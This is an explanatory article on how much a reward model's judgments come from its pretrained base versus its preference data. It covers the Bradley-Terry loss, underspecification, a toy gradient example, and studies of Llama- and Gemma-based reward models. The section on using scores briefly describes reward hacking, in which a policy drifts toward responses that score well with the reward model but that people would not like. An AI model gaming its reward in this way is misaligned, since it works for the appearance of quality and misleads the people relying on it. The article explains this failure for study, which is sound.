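# How much of a reward model's judgment comes from preference data and how much from its pretrained base

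## What is a reward model, and what does it start from?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number meant to predict how much people would prefer that response. Developers use these scores to train AI assistants because training requires judgments on far more answers than the tens of thousands that people can compare by hand. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

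Developers usually build a reward model by taking an existing language model, changing its output, and training it further on examples of human choices. The existing model is called the base model, and its associations carry over into the reward model.

### From predicting text to giving a score

The base model's training begins with pretraining. A network with random initial parameters processes a vast collection of documents, and an algorithm adjusts those parameters so that the network gives more probability to each token that actually comes next. A token is a word or a piece of one, so "learning" may split into "learn" and "-ing". Meta's Llama 3 models were trained on more than 15 trillion tokens of internet text, according to the tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). Nobody marks this text as good or bad, but predicting it well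 requires picking up patterns in attitude, such as which words tend to appear near praise, as well as grammar and facts.

A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of the largest Llama 3.1 model continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output began with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and other fragments of web pages. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, which applies the next-token training used in pretraining to a much smaller set of prompts paired with good answers. OpenAI used about 13,000 such prompts for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

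"Base model" can therefore mean a language model that has only been pretrained or one that has also been instruction-tuned. Most developers of reward models choose the second kind, which seems to make the reward model more accurate. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from the pretrained-only and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using the same mixture of preference data. The best reward model built on the instruction-tuned version averaged 72.8 on their accuracy benchmark, compared with 64.9 for the best one built on the pretrained-only version.

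To turn a language model into a reward model, developers replace its last layer. The original layer turns the network's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, about 128,000 of them for Llama 3. Its replacement, a "linear head", computes a single score as a weighted sum of the internal state at the final token of the response. If the internal state is a list of 4,096 values, the head has 4,097 adjustable parameters (one weight for each value, plus a constant), while the rest of the network has billions. The head's parameters start out arbitrary, so the first scores are meaningless, but the internal state it uses comes from the base model.

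### Learning from pairs

The preference data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the prompt asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The response labeled better is a draft of a polite apology with a reason and a new date. The other tells the student to say they were busy and leave the professor to deal with it.

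Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses per prompt, so each ranking gives 6 to 36 pairs. The contractors who produced the training labels agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. Labels can also come from language models. One of the datasets that Malik and colleagues used has 270,000 pairs labeled by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Since people disagree, the standard approach treats each choice as a matter of probability. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons, gives every item a positive strength. An item's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of response y to prompt x is e raised to the power r(x, y), where r is the reward model's score, the formula becomes

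P(y₂ preferred to y₁ | x) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a gap of one point gives 73 percent. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the label:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)), averaged over all pairs.

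Suppose the polite email scores 1.2 and the curt one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model assigns the label a probability of σ(0.8), or 0.69, and the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training widens the gap in favor of the chosen response, with a strength equal to one minus the probability. That is 0.31 in the first case, 0.69 in the second, and only 0.02 once the gap reaches four points. The preference data therefore change the model most where its scores conflict with the labels, and very little where it already ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin.

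### Why raw scores from two models do not compare

Only the difference between two scores enters the loss, and this has an awkward consequence. Take any reward model r and add to it a quantity C(x) that may vary from prompt to prompt but is the same for every response to a given prompt. Call the result r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x). Then

r′(x, y₂) − r′(x, y₁) = r(x, y₂) + C(x) − r(x, y₁) − C(x) = r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁).

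The constant cancels, so the probabilities and the loss don't change. With C(x) = 100, the two emails score 101.2 and 100.4, and the loss is still 0.37. This means r and r′ fit any set of preference data equally well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, states this as a lemma. Its second lemma is that two such reward functions also lead to the same optimal assistant under the training objective described below.

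The zero point of a reward model is therefore arbitrary, and developers who need a fixed one have to set it themselves. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, wanted to combine several reward models by taking the median or minimum score, which is meaningless if each model has its own C(x). They added a small penalty that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

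Scores from different reward models can lie far apart. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) had each of ten openly available reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Across the tokens that the models share, the average score ranged from about −30 in one model to about +17 in another. One small model gave "Hitler" −9.5, close to the bottom of its range, while −9.3 was the average score in a larger model from a different developer.

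The spread of the scores also differed, with variances from under 0.001 to about 12. Adding a constant to the scores can't explain this, because it leaves the variance unchanged. The Bradley-Terry loss depends on the scale of the scores, so doubling the scores of the two emails would raise the probability from 0.69 to 0.83. But developers stop training at different points, and some use other losses, so in practice the scale is no more comparable between models than the zero point.

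Researchers get around this in two ways. The first is to keep only the order of the responses. Christian and colleagues compared their ten models by Kendall's τ, a correlation that depends only on how often two rankings put a pair of items in the same order. Ranks are unaffected by C(x) and scale, but they discard the size of the gaps between scores. The second is to standardize: subtract the average score of all responses to the prompt, which removes C(x), then divide by their standard deviation, which removes the scale. Both steps have to be done within a single prompt. A correlation computed on raw scores pooled over many prompts still contains each model's C(x), which can make two reward models look more or less alike for reasons unrelated to which responses they favor.

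### How developers use the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. A language model generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The language model does not change. C(x) does not affect which response is selected, because it shifts all n scores by the same amount.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the score changes the language model. The model in training, known as the policy, generates responses to a stock of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left unchecked, this process finds the reward model's mistakes: the policy drifts toward responses that score well and that people would not in fact like, a failure known as reward hacking. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting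 model, and the policy π maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the starting model, usually the instruction-tuned one, and β sets how strongly the new model is penalized for moving away from it. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of the new model's probability for a response divided by the starting model's. It is zero when the two models are identical. Best-of-n selection also moves the output away from the starting model, but by a limited amount. Eisenstein and colleagues cite an upper bound of log n − (n − 1)/n for the divergence, or about 1.8 for n = 16.

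The penalized objective has an exact solution, which Zeng and colleagues derive:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The best possible policy is the starting model reweighted by the exponential of the score. C(x) cancels again, this time against Z(x).

The formula also shows how much small differences in score can matter. Malik and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their main reinforcement learning runs. At that value, the gap of 0.8 between the two emails multiplies the odds of the polite one by e^16, or nearly nine million. Actual training stops well short of this optimum, but a slight leaning in the reward model can still become a strong one in the assistant. The base model can influence the assistant both through π_ref and, if the reward model was built from the same language model, through r. The KL penalty limits drift from π_ref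 but does not correct what the base model contributes to r.

### How much data each stage has

Preference datasets are small compared with pretraining datasets. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used two, with about 77,000 and 850,000 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues drew their comparisons from 33,000 prompts. Developers usually train on the pairs only once because repeated passes risk overfitting, although eight of Malik and colleagues' eighteen best reward models were trained on their pairs twice.

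Llama 3 was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, far more than these preference datasets contain. Christian and colleagues cut off each prompt with its response at 1,024 tokens, so their 77,000 pairs, with two such texts each, contain at most about 158 million tokens. The pretraining text is at least roughly 95,000 times larger than that, and more than 8,000 times larger than the set of 850,000 pairs. Each preference label records a choice between two responses and carries at most one bit of information, so 77,000 labels come to less than ten kilobytes.

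Preference training comes last and acts directly on the score, and even a small amount of late training can change a model considerably. Lambert gives the example of OLMoE Instruct, a small language model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 after the institute revised only the later stages of its training. But the preference pairs cover a limited range of prompts and responses. For a response unlike any of them, the score depends on how the network generalizes from the pairs, using representations that came at least initially from the base model.

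Christian and colleagues compare two reward models that one developer trained on the same preferences, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. On the prompt about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" and the Llama-based model to forms of "Freedom".

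## What counts as preference signal, and what counts as prior?

The "Love" and "Freedom" models had the same developer and the same preference data, so the base model most likely explains the difference between them. Inspecting only one of the models would not confirm this, because the base and the data both shaped the same parameters. Researchers can separate the two influences by changing either the base or the data, keeping everything else the same, and retraining to see which judgments change.

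The inherited prior is the part of a reward model's judgment that changes when someone swaps the base model and keeps the preference data. The part learned from the data is what changes when someone keeps the base model and swaps the data instead. Because a model can also learn accidental patterns in the dataset, only some of what it learns is preference signal, the part that reflects what the people labeling the pairs valued.

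Let g(B, D) be the gap between the scores of two responses to one prompt, for a reward model trained from base B on dataset D. Then

effect of the base = g(B₂, D) − g(B₁, D)

effect of the data = g(B, D₂) − g(B, D₁).

Gaps are free of the constant C(x), but their scale still needs standardizing unless the comparison only concerns which response wins.

Christian and colleagues trained reward models from instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings, and on each base they varied the source and number of preference pairs. Switching the base also changes the pretraining text, instruction tuning, size and vocabulary all at once, so the inherited prior covers all of them. Training the same base on the same data with a new random seed changes some judgments too, so a difference between bases means little unless it exceeds the difference between two such runs.

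### Why the shares need not add up

A percentage split, such as 30 percent base and 70 percent data, works only if the base has the same effect whichever dataset the developer uses. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on many combinations of base and data, and their results on math questions show how this condition can fail. Each question has one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the figures give the percentage of questions on which the reward model scored the correct response highest. Tulu 3 8B SFT is an instruction-tuned descendant of Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct comes from Alibaba. The Tulu data are the 270,000 pairs with labels from GPT-4o, and the Skywork data are about 80,000 pairs from existing collections.

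| Base model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Effect of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 62.3 | 60.7 | −1.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 64.5 | 71.6 | +7.1 |
| Effect of the base | +2.2 | +10.9 | |

The top left and bottom right models differ by 9.3 points. If we change the base first and the data second, the base accounts for 2.2 of those points and the data for 7.1. If we change the data first, the data account for −1.6 points and the base for 10.9. The base's share is therefore 24 percent or 117 percent, depending on the order. Statisticians call the 8.7-point difference between the two results an interaction. It comes from the combination of base and data, so any rule for dividing it between them is a convention.

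This interaction may be partly accidental. The test has 183 math questions, so 8.7 points is 16 questions, and each score is the best of several training runs. The model that scored 64.5 was trained on the Tulu data twice. After a single pass, the same base scored 70.5, which would shrink the interaction to 2.7 points. So the effect of a base can also depend on the training recipe.

The answer also depends on the test items. On factual accuracy, replacing the Tulu data with the Skywork data lowered the scores of five similarly sized bases by 8.5 to 12.9 points, while the bases differed by at most 6.3 points when the data was the same. On math, Malik and colleagues concluded that the base matters far more. The choice of bases matters too. With the Skywork data, Tulu 3 8B SFT and Qwen score 10.9 points apart on math, but Tulu 3 8B SFT and a further-trained version of the same model score only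 2.8 points apart. Swapping bases will not reveal a leaning that all of them share. Any estimate of how much comes from the base therefore applies only to a stated set of bases, datasets and test items.

### Inherited does not mean wrong

A reward model's judgment can be right or wrong whether it comes from the pretrained base or from the preference data.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inherited** | Reward models built on Qwen are good at recognizing correct math answers | Reward models lean toward responses written by their own base model |
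| **Learned** | With the Skywork data, a reward model gets much better at preferring on-topic answers | A reward model marks down web addresses, which mostly occur in rejected answers |

Both examples of inheritance come from Malik and colleagues. When they trained reward models on the two datasets combined, the one based on Qwen scored 71.6 on math, compared with 57.9 for the one based on Tulu 3 8B SFT and 69.9 for one based on a Llama model ten times Qwen's size. Qwen's instruction-tuned models are strong at math, and the reward model seems to keep that skill.

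To test whether reward models favor output from their own base model, researchers had them rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked the output of their own base, or its close relatives, somewhat higher than other reward models did. This held when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. The conflicting rankings cannot all be right, but the test does not show which reward model judges a given response correctly.

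One example of a correct judgment learned from preference data compares two reward models trained from the same base, Tulu 3 8B SFT. On a test of whether a reward model prefers a relevant answer to three that miss the question, the model trained on the Tulu data scored 71.3 percent and the one trained on the Skywork data scored 93.7 percent.

The web address example comes from *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a blog post on a reward model built from GPT-J, an older language model. Some of the reward model's internal features responded to parts of web addresses and lowered the score. A commenter searched the training data, a collection of comparisons from Anthropic, and found "https://" only in the rejected response in 940 pairs and only in the preferred one in 199. The labelers seem unlikely to have objected to links as such. The counts make it plausible that the model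 learned the penalty from this data, but nobody tested this by retraining it on different data.

Other cases are harder to classify as signal or prior. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one response contained technical jargon, that response was labeled as preferred 54.4 percent of the time. The study then tested four reward models trained on Skywork data on pairs in which one response was a rewrite with more jargon. The models disagreed with the majority of human judges on more than half of these pairs, and they favored jargon more often than people did. The models may have exaggerated a weak pattern in the data, or their pretrained bases may already have associated jargon with quality.

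Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained on extra pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature loses. Across jargon and four other features, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. So preference data can reduce such a bias, but this result does not establish where the bias came from.

### A toy reward model

Two models can learn from the same labels and end up with different values. An invented example shows one way this can happen. Suppose responses differ only in agency, which concerns individual goals and achievement, and communion, which concerns relationships with others. (Christian and colleagues found that Llama-based reward models lean toward agency and Gemma-based ones toward communion.) In every training pair, the preferred response has one more unit of each.

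Base A's two features are 3 × agency and 1 × communion, and base B's are 1 × agency and 3 × communion. The reward model's score is a weighted sum of its base's two features, with both weights starting at zero. Let d be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. For every pair, d is (3, 1) with base A and (1, 3) with base B.

Each step of gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss changes the weights w by

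η · (1 − p) · d,

where η is the step size and p is the probability the model currently gives the label. At the start p is 0.5, so with η = 0.1 the first step takes base A's weights from (0, 0) to (0.15, 0.05). Later steps are smaller, but they all point the same way. After any amount of training the weights are k · (3, 1) for base A and k · (1, 3) for base B, with the same positive number k.

The two models are indistinguishable on the training pairs, because the gap is 3k · 3 + k · 1 = 10k for base A and k · 1 + 3k · 3 = 10k for base B. Once k reaches 0.4, the gap is 4 and both models give every label a probability of 98 percent.

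In a new pair, one response has one unit of agency and no communion, and the other has one unit of communion and no agency. Base A represents them as (3, 0) and (0, 1), so their scores are 9k and k. With base B, the scores are k and 9k. At k = 0.4, model A gives the agentic response a 96 percent chance of winning, and model B gives it 4 percent. A feature's scale affects the score twice, because a larger feature gets a larger weight, which then multiplies the larger feature.

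Both models learned from the labels that agency and communion are good, but the labels contained nothing about which matters more, so the base determined that. Suppose the developer adds an equal number of pairs in which people chose the response with one unit more communion and one unit less agency. For base A the differences are now (3, 1) and (−3, 1). Agency cancels out, and only communion gets a weight. The same happens with base B, so both models now rank every pair the same way. The inherited prior had a large effect with the first dataset and has no effect on the rankings with the second, so the base and the preference data interact.

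The ratio of 9 to 1 is specific to plain gradient descent. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a linear model can fit every label, this method gradually turns the weights toward the maximum-margin separator. This separator makes the smallest gap in the training data as large as possible for a weight vector of a given length. In the toy model, the weights point in that direction from the first step.

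Language model developers mostly use Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam tends toward a different solution, one that limits the largest single weight instead of the overall length. In the toy model, Adam would give both features equal weight, and the 9 to 1 would become 3 to 1. But *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that Adam's solution can also depend on the dataset and on how many examples it processes at a time. The choice of optimizer changes how strongly each base in the toy model favors an attribute, but not which attribute it favors.

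### What the data never vary

A base can influence the reward through the starting values of the weights as well as the scale of the features. Suppose the toy model has a third feature, formality, and the two responses in every training pair are equally formal. Base A's difference is then d = (3, 1, 0). If the weight on formality starts at 0.5, it stays there, because every training step adds zero to it. On a new pair that differs only in formality, that starting weight determines which response gets the higher reward.

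More generally, the final weights equal the starting weights plus a weighted sum of the training differences. Any part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to all those differences does not change. *LEVI* (2024), a paper on fine-tuning, similarly argues that data cannot change the weight of a misleading feature from pretraining if they never vary along that feature. It adds that a fine-tuned model can end up with misleading features from both pretraining and fine-tuning.

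Longer training does not fix this. Soudry and colleagues proved that the starting point's influence becomes negligible relative to the rest of the weights, which keep growing, although the direction of the weights converges only logarithmically. But on a pair that differs only in formality, the weights that have grown are multiplied by zero, so they do not affect the comparison.

### Where real networks differ

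The head of a reward model is usually new, so training only the head would leave its weights random in directions along which the data never vary, and the base would matter only through its features. In practice, developers usually also train the network below the head, where the starting weights come from the base. Christian and colleagues discuss reward models that retain even more of the base by keeping its original language head and adding a penalty to preserve the network's ability to generate text.

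When the network below the head is trained too, the features change. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyzed this in a two-layer linear network. Fine-tuning changes the features of inputs along directions present in the training data, but not along perpendicular directions. Meanwhile, the head adapts to the changed features, so it does not fit the old features of unfamiliar inputs.

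In experiments with image classifiers on ten datasets, full fine-tuning reached an average accuracy of 85 percent on familiar data, compared with 83 percent for training only the head. On unfamiliar data, full fine-tuning reached only 59 percent, compared with 66 percent for training only the head. If reward models behave similarly, fine-tuning also affects their scores for unusual responses. Those scores may combine old features and new weights in a way that neither the base model nor the labelers' preferences would explain alone.

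It is uncertain how much a reward model's features change during preference training. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that most of them already exist after pretraining and change only a little, but calls this an unsubstantiated hypothesis. The rule about perpendicular directions also doesn't hold exactly in a deep network, because all inputs pass through many of the same parameters, so training on one kind of text can affect scores for another.

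The toy model also assumes that agency and communion always rise together, but real data separate such attributes at least some of the time. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They built datasets with two partly independent features and varied how well each feature predicted the label and how easily a network could extract it, which they called its availability. Amplifying a feature, as the toy bases do, makes it more available.

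Linear models showed little bias toward the amplified feature, because the data contained enough information to weight the two features properly. But networks with a nonlinear hidden layer relied more on the amplified feature when each feature predicted the label 90 percent of the time, and with enough amplification they did so even when it was the worse predictor. Deeper networks were more biased. So a deep network could inherit a bias from its pretrained base even when the preference data separate the attributes.

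*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) describes a related finding about language models from Lovering and colleagues in 2021. They found that they could predict a feature's influence after fine-tuning from how easy it was to extract after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data gave for it.

Finally, labelers often disagree, so a reward model can't fit every label as the toy model does unless it memorizes the noise. Developers also stop training long before reaching the limits in these theorems.

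### Many models fit the same data

The toy model is a case of underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on new data of the same kind. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on other kinds of data. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that for linear classifiers, infinitely many solutions can have zero training error, and the optimizer picks one of them.

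D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard epidemic model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.5 with a D of 4 gives a growth rate of 0.25 per day, and so does a β of 0.35 with a D of 10. But by the model's equations, the first epidemic peaks with about 15 percent of the population infected at once and the second with about 36 percent. In the researchers' simulations, the starting value of D in the fitting determined the forecast, much as the choice of base determines the result in the toy reward model.

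The same problem appears in real genetic data. Many genetic variants occur together, so a model that predicts a trait can use one or another with almost no change in accuracy. Researchers built 1,000 such models to predict eye pressure, using largely British data. All of them did about equally well on further British data, but their accuracy varied widely on people from other backgrounds. A model's performance on the first group was only weakly related to its performance on the second (a rank correlation of 0.135).

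D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures in which the training data reward the wrong behavior. Their example of the latter is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The penalty on web addresses looks like the same kind of failure, and those preference pairs would push any base trained on them toward it. A lean toward agency or communion that changes with the base is underspecification. Labels that reward the wrong behavior need correcting, while underspecification calls for additional pairs that separate attributes that vary together in the existing ones.

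Eisenstein and colleagues applied the concept to reward models. They concluded that preference annotations leave the reward underspecified once an assistant's responses drift away from those in the training data. Part of their evidence was that reward models differing only in their pretraining seed disagreed on such responses. Unlike adding C(x), this underspecification can change which response gets the higher reward.

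Testing on held-out preference pairs will not expose the problem if those pairs come from the same source as the training data, because both toy models would get every such pair right. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular behavior. For the toy models, a single pair that sets agency against communion would expose the problem.

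## Do reward models still differ by base after the same preference training?

Christian and colleagues (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma still lean differently between agency and communion after identical preference training. More preference data narrowed the gap, and they estimate that mitigating it takes roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. They first examined reward models published by other developers, then looked for the same leaning in the base models, and then trained new reward models under controlled conditions.

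### Every token as an answer

The underlying method is exhaustive token search, which Christian and colleagues introduced in 2025. It scores every token in a model's vocabulary as a complete response, producing a full ranking of one-token answers. The method is impractical for longer answers because Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens allows more than 65 billion two-token responses.

It is easy to read too much into such rankings. In the "Freedom" model, forms of that word took the top three places with scores of 3.27 to 3.36, but "LOVE" came fourth with 3.25, and scores went as low as −11.4. The "Love" model's top twenty included "wonder", "hope" and "bliss" but no word for freedom. The 2026 paper uses word lists from psychology, rather than striking examples, to compare the two families systematically.

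### Word lists and 54 prompts

The first list, the Big Two dictionary, covers agency and communion. It stores stems such as "achiev*", where the asterisk stands for any ending. Christian and colleagues expanded the stems into plausible words by hand, because automatic completion turned "win*" into "winter". The second list, the Moral Foundations Dictionary 2, covers care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They used its words for virtues but not those for vices.

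All ten reward models ranked in the top 40 of RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Four are built on Gemma 2 and six on a version of Llama 3. The 54 prompts are variations on one question. Half ask for the greatest, best or "most good" thing, and half for the worst, "most bad" or "most terrible" thing. Each adjective appears with three endings ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and three ways of asking for a single word.

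For each model and prompt, the researchers ranked 263 entries from the Big Two list and 2,040 from the moral foundations list, and took the median rank of each category. Here they scored the listed words directly instead of searching the whole vocabulary, which let them include words longer than one token.

On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences had a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.40 to 0.43, where values around 0.5 are conventionally called medium. The two families overlap a great deal. If both followed bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.4 would mean that a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61 percent of the time.

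The difference is also relative, because even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their top tokens on average. Among the tokens that both vocabularies share, the ten highest-scoring ones for a Gemma-based model included an average of five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for a Llama-based model.

The pattern reversed on the negative prompts, where Llama-based models ranked communion words higher as answers to "the worst thing ever" and Gemma-based models ranked agency words higher. This reversal suggests that the models score the words as better or worse answers to the question. If they simply gave certain words high scores whatever the question, as many reward models do to some extent with frequent words, the difference would be the same on both kinds of prompt.

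The moral foundations pass this check less well:

| Dimension | Family that ranks it higher, positive prompts | Family that ranks it higher, negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama | Gemma |
| Communion | Gemma | Llama |
| Care | Gemma | Llama |
| Fairness | Llama | No clear difference |
| Authority | Llama | Llama |
| Loyalty | Gemma | Gemma |
| Sanctity | Gemma | Gemma |

Care is the only category where the difference between model families reverses when the framing changes. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, one family ranked the words higher under both framings, so those differences may have more to do with the words than with values.

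Comparing the ten published models cannot isolate the effect of the base, because their sizes, developers and training data also differ. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. The 2025 paper's analysis of these models linked the base to 27 percent of the variance in how far their rankings diverge, but some of that may be due to the other differences.

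### The same leaning before reward training

If the leaning comes from the base, it should exist before anyone trains a reward model. To test this, Christian and colleagues gave the same 54 prompts to the language models themselves, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, and recorded the log probability that each model assigned to each word as the answer. The words were 82 nouns from the Big Two list that are single tokens in both vocabularies.

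In the instruction-tuned versions, Llama ranked agency words higher on positive prompts, Gemma ranked communion words higher, and both differences reversed on negative prompts. This three-way pattern had an F of 58.3 in an analysis of variance, where chance alone would give a value near 1. The pretrained-only versions showed the same pattern, with an F of 43.2.

Each of these tests compares 216 medians, from two models, two categories and 54 prompts. The prompts are close paraphrases of one another, so the high F values show that the result holds when the prompt is reworded, but they are much weaker evidence about other questions.

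### Treating two language models as a reward model

A second analysis drops the word lists and asks which tokens separate Llama from Gemma most. It rests on the formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) also use in *Reward Bias Substitution*: the starting model π_ref, multiplied by e^(r(x, y)/β) and divided by Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

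r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is a constant of the C(x) kind. Direct Preference Optimization relies on the same rearrangement. Christian and colleagues apply it to two language models, π₁ and π₂, that nobody trained from one another, and define an implicit reward:

r₁→₂(x, y) = β · log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)) + c(x).

To check this, we can multiply π₁ by e^(r₁→₂/β). The π₁ cancels, leaving π₂ times a factor that depends only on the prompt, which normalizing removes. Ideal reinforcement learning starting from π₁ with this reward would therefore end exactly at π₂. This requires that the two models share a set of possible responses and that π₁ give some probability to everything π₂ can produce. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, the reward is high for tokens that are more probable under Llama than under Gemma.

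(Christian and colleagues write the tuned model with e^(β·r), from which a factor of 1/β would follow, but print β in the implicit reward. The factor only stretches the scale, so the ranking of tokens is the same either way.)

In practice, rare tokens spoil this measure. Both models give almost every token in the vocabulary a tiny probability, and the logarithm turns differences between tiny numbers into large scores. The repair is to weight each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. With p for the first model's probability and q for the second's, the mixture-weighted log ratio is

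½ (p + q) · (log q − log p).

Some invented numbers show the effect:

| Token | p (Gemma) | q (Llama) | log q − log p | Mixture-weighted log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.05 | 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.81 |
| A stray code fragment | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁷ | 11.5 | 0.0000006 |

The plain log ratio differs between the models far more for the code fragment than for "Freedom", although neither model would ever answer with the fragment. The weighting reverses this order, but the weighted score is no longer a reward that would turn one model into the other, so it is useful only for describing how they differ.

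Christian and colleagues tested eight candidate measures on a model with a known change. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer positive prompts with one of ten authority words, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", then checked which measures ranked those words at the top on prompts outside the training set. Four measures ranked all ten at the top when the prompts had the same chat formatting as in training. Without that formatting, the mixture-weighted log ratio and a version weighted by q alone tied for best. The researchers chose the mixture-weighted version because swapping the two models changes only its sign.

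They then compared the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma 2 2B on the prompt about the greatest thing ever. Of 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score, 0.50. "Love" had the second lowest, −0.39, above only the asterisks that mark bold text. Nobody had picked these words in advance, so the difference between freedom and love appears to be among the largest between the two models, at least for this question.

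The same comparison across three sizes of Gemma 2 and the Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters gives 21 pairs. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21, and "Love" was always among the bottom two tokens. The result extends beyond two small models, but all 21 pairs compare the same two model families, so they are not independent confirmations.

The gap also grows with the size of the Gemma model. Against Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the two words' scores is 0.89 for Gemma 2 2B, 1.45 for the 9B version and 1.94 for the 27B version. Larger models may have a stronger leaning, or they may just put more probability on their most likely answer, which would raise the mixture-weighted score even if that answer stayed the same.

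### Training on identical data

The evidence so far consists of parallels between base models and reward models. In controlled runs, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same preference pairs. They used two non-overlapping datasets: the 77,000 Skywork pairs, and subsets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a larger collection called Unified Feedback. Every run used the same loss, learning rate and batch size, and made two passes over its data.

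All runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. LoRA freezes the original weights. For a given weight matrix, it trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the original. The rank, here 32, limits how complex that addition can be.

The researchers saved a copy of each model every 1,000 training steps and ran exhaustive token search on each copy. On the Skywork data, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four copies, and stabilized about a third of the way through training. At 16 pairs per step, the models had trained on about 51,000 pairs by then, which is less than one pass through the dataset. A second pass did not close the gap.

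The words whose rankings changed most between the first and last saved copies of each model fit this account, with each model moving toward the other's starting point. The Gemma-based model raised its ranking of "choice" and lowered "neighbors", "teachers" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised "compromises", "marriages" and "families" and lowered "accuracy" and "decision".

Preference training continued to change the token rankings after the gap between the two families on agency and communion had stabilized. At step 4,000 of 9,578, the Llama-based model's ranking had a Kendall's τ of about 0.75 with its final ranking, so roughly one pair of tokens in eight was still in the opposite order from the final one.

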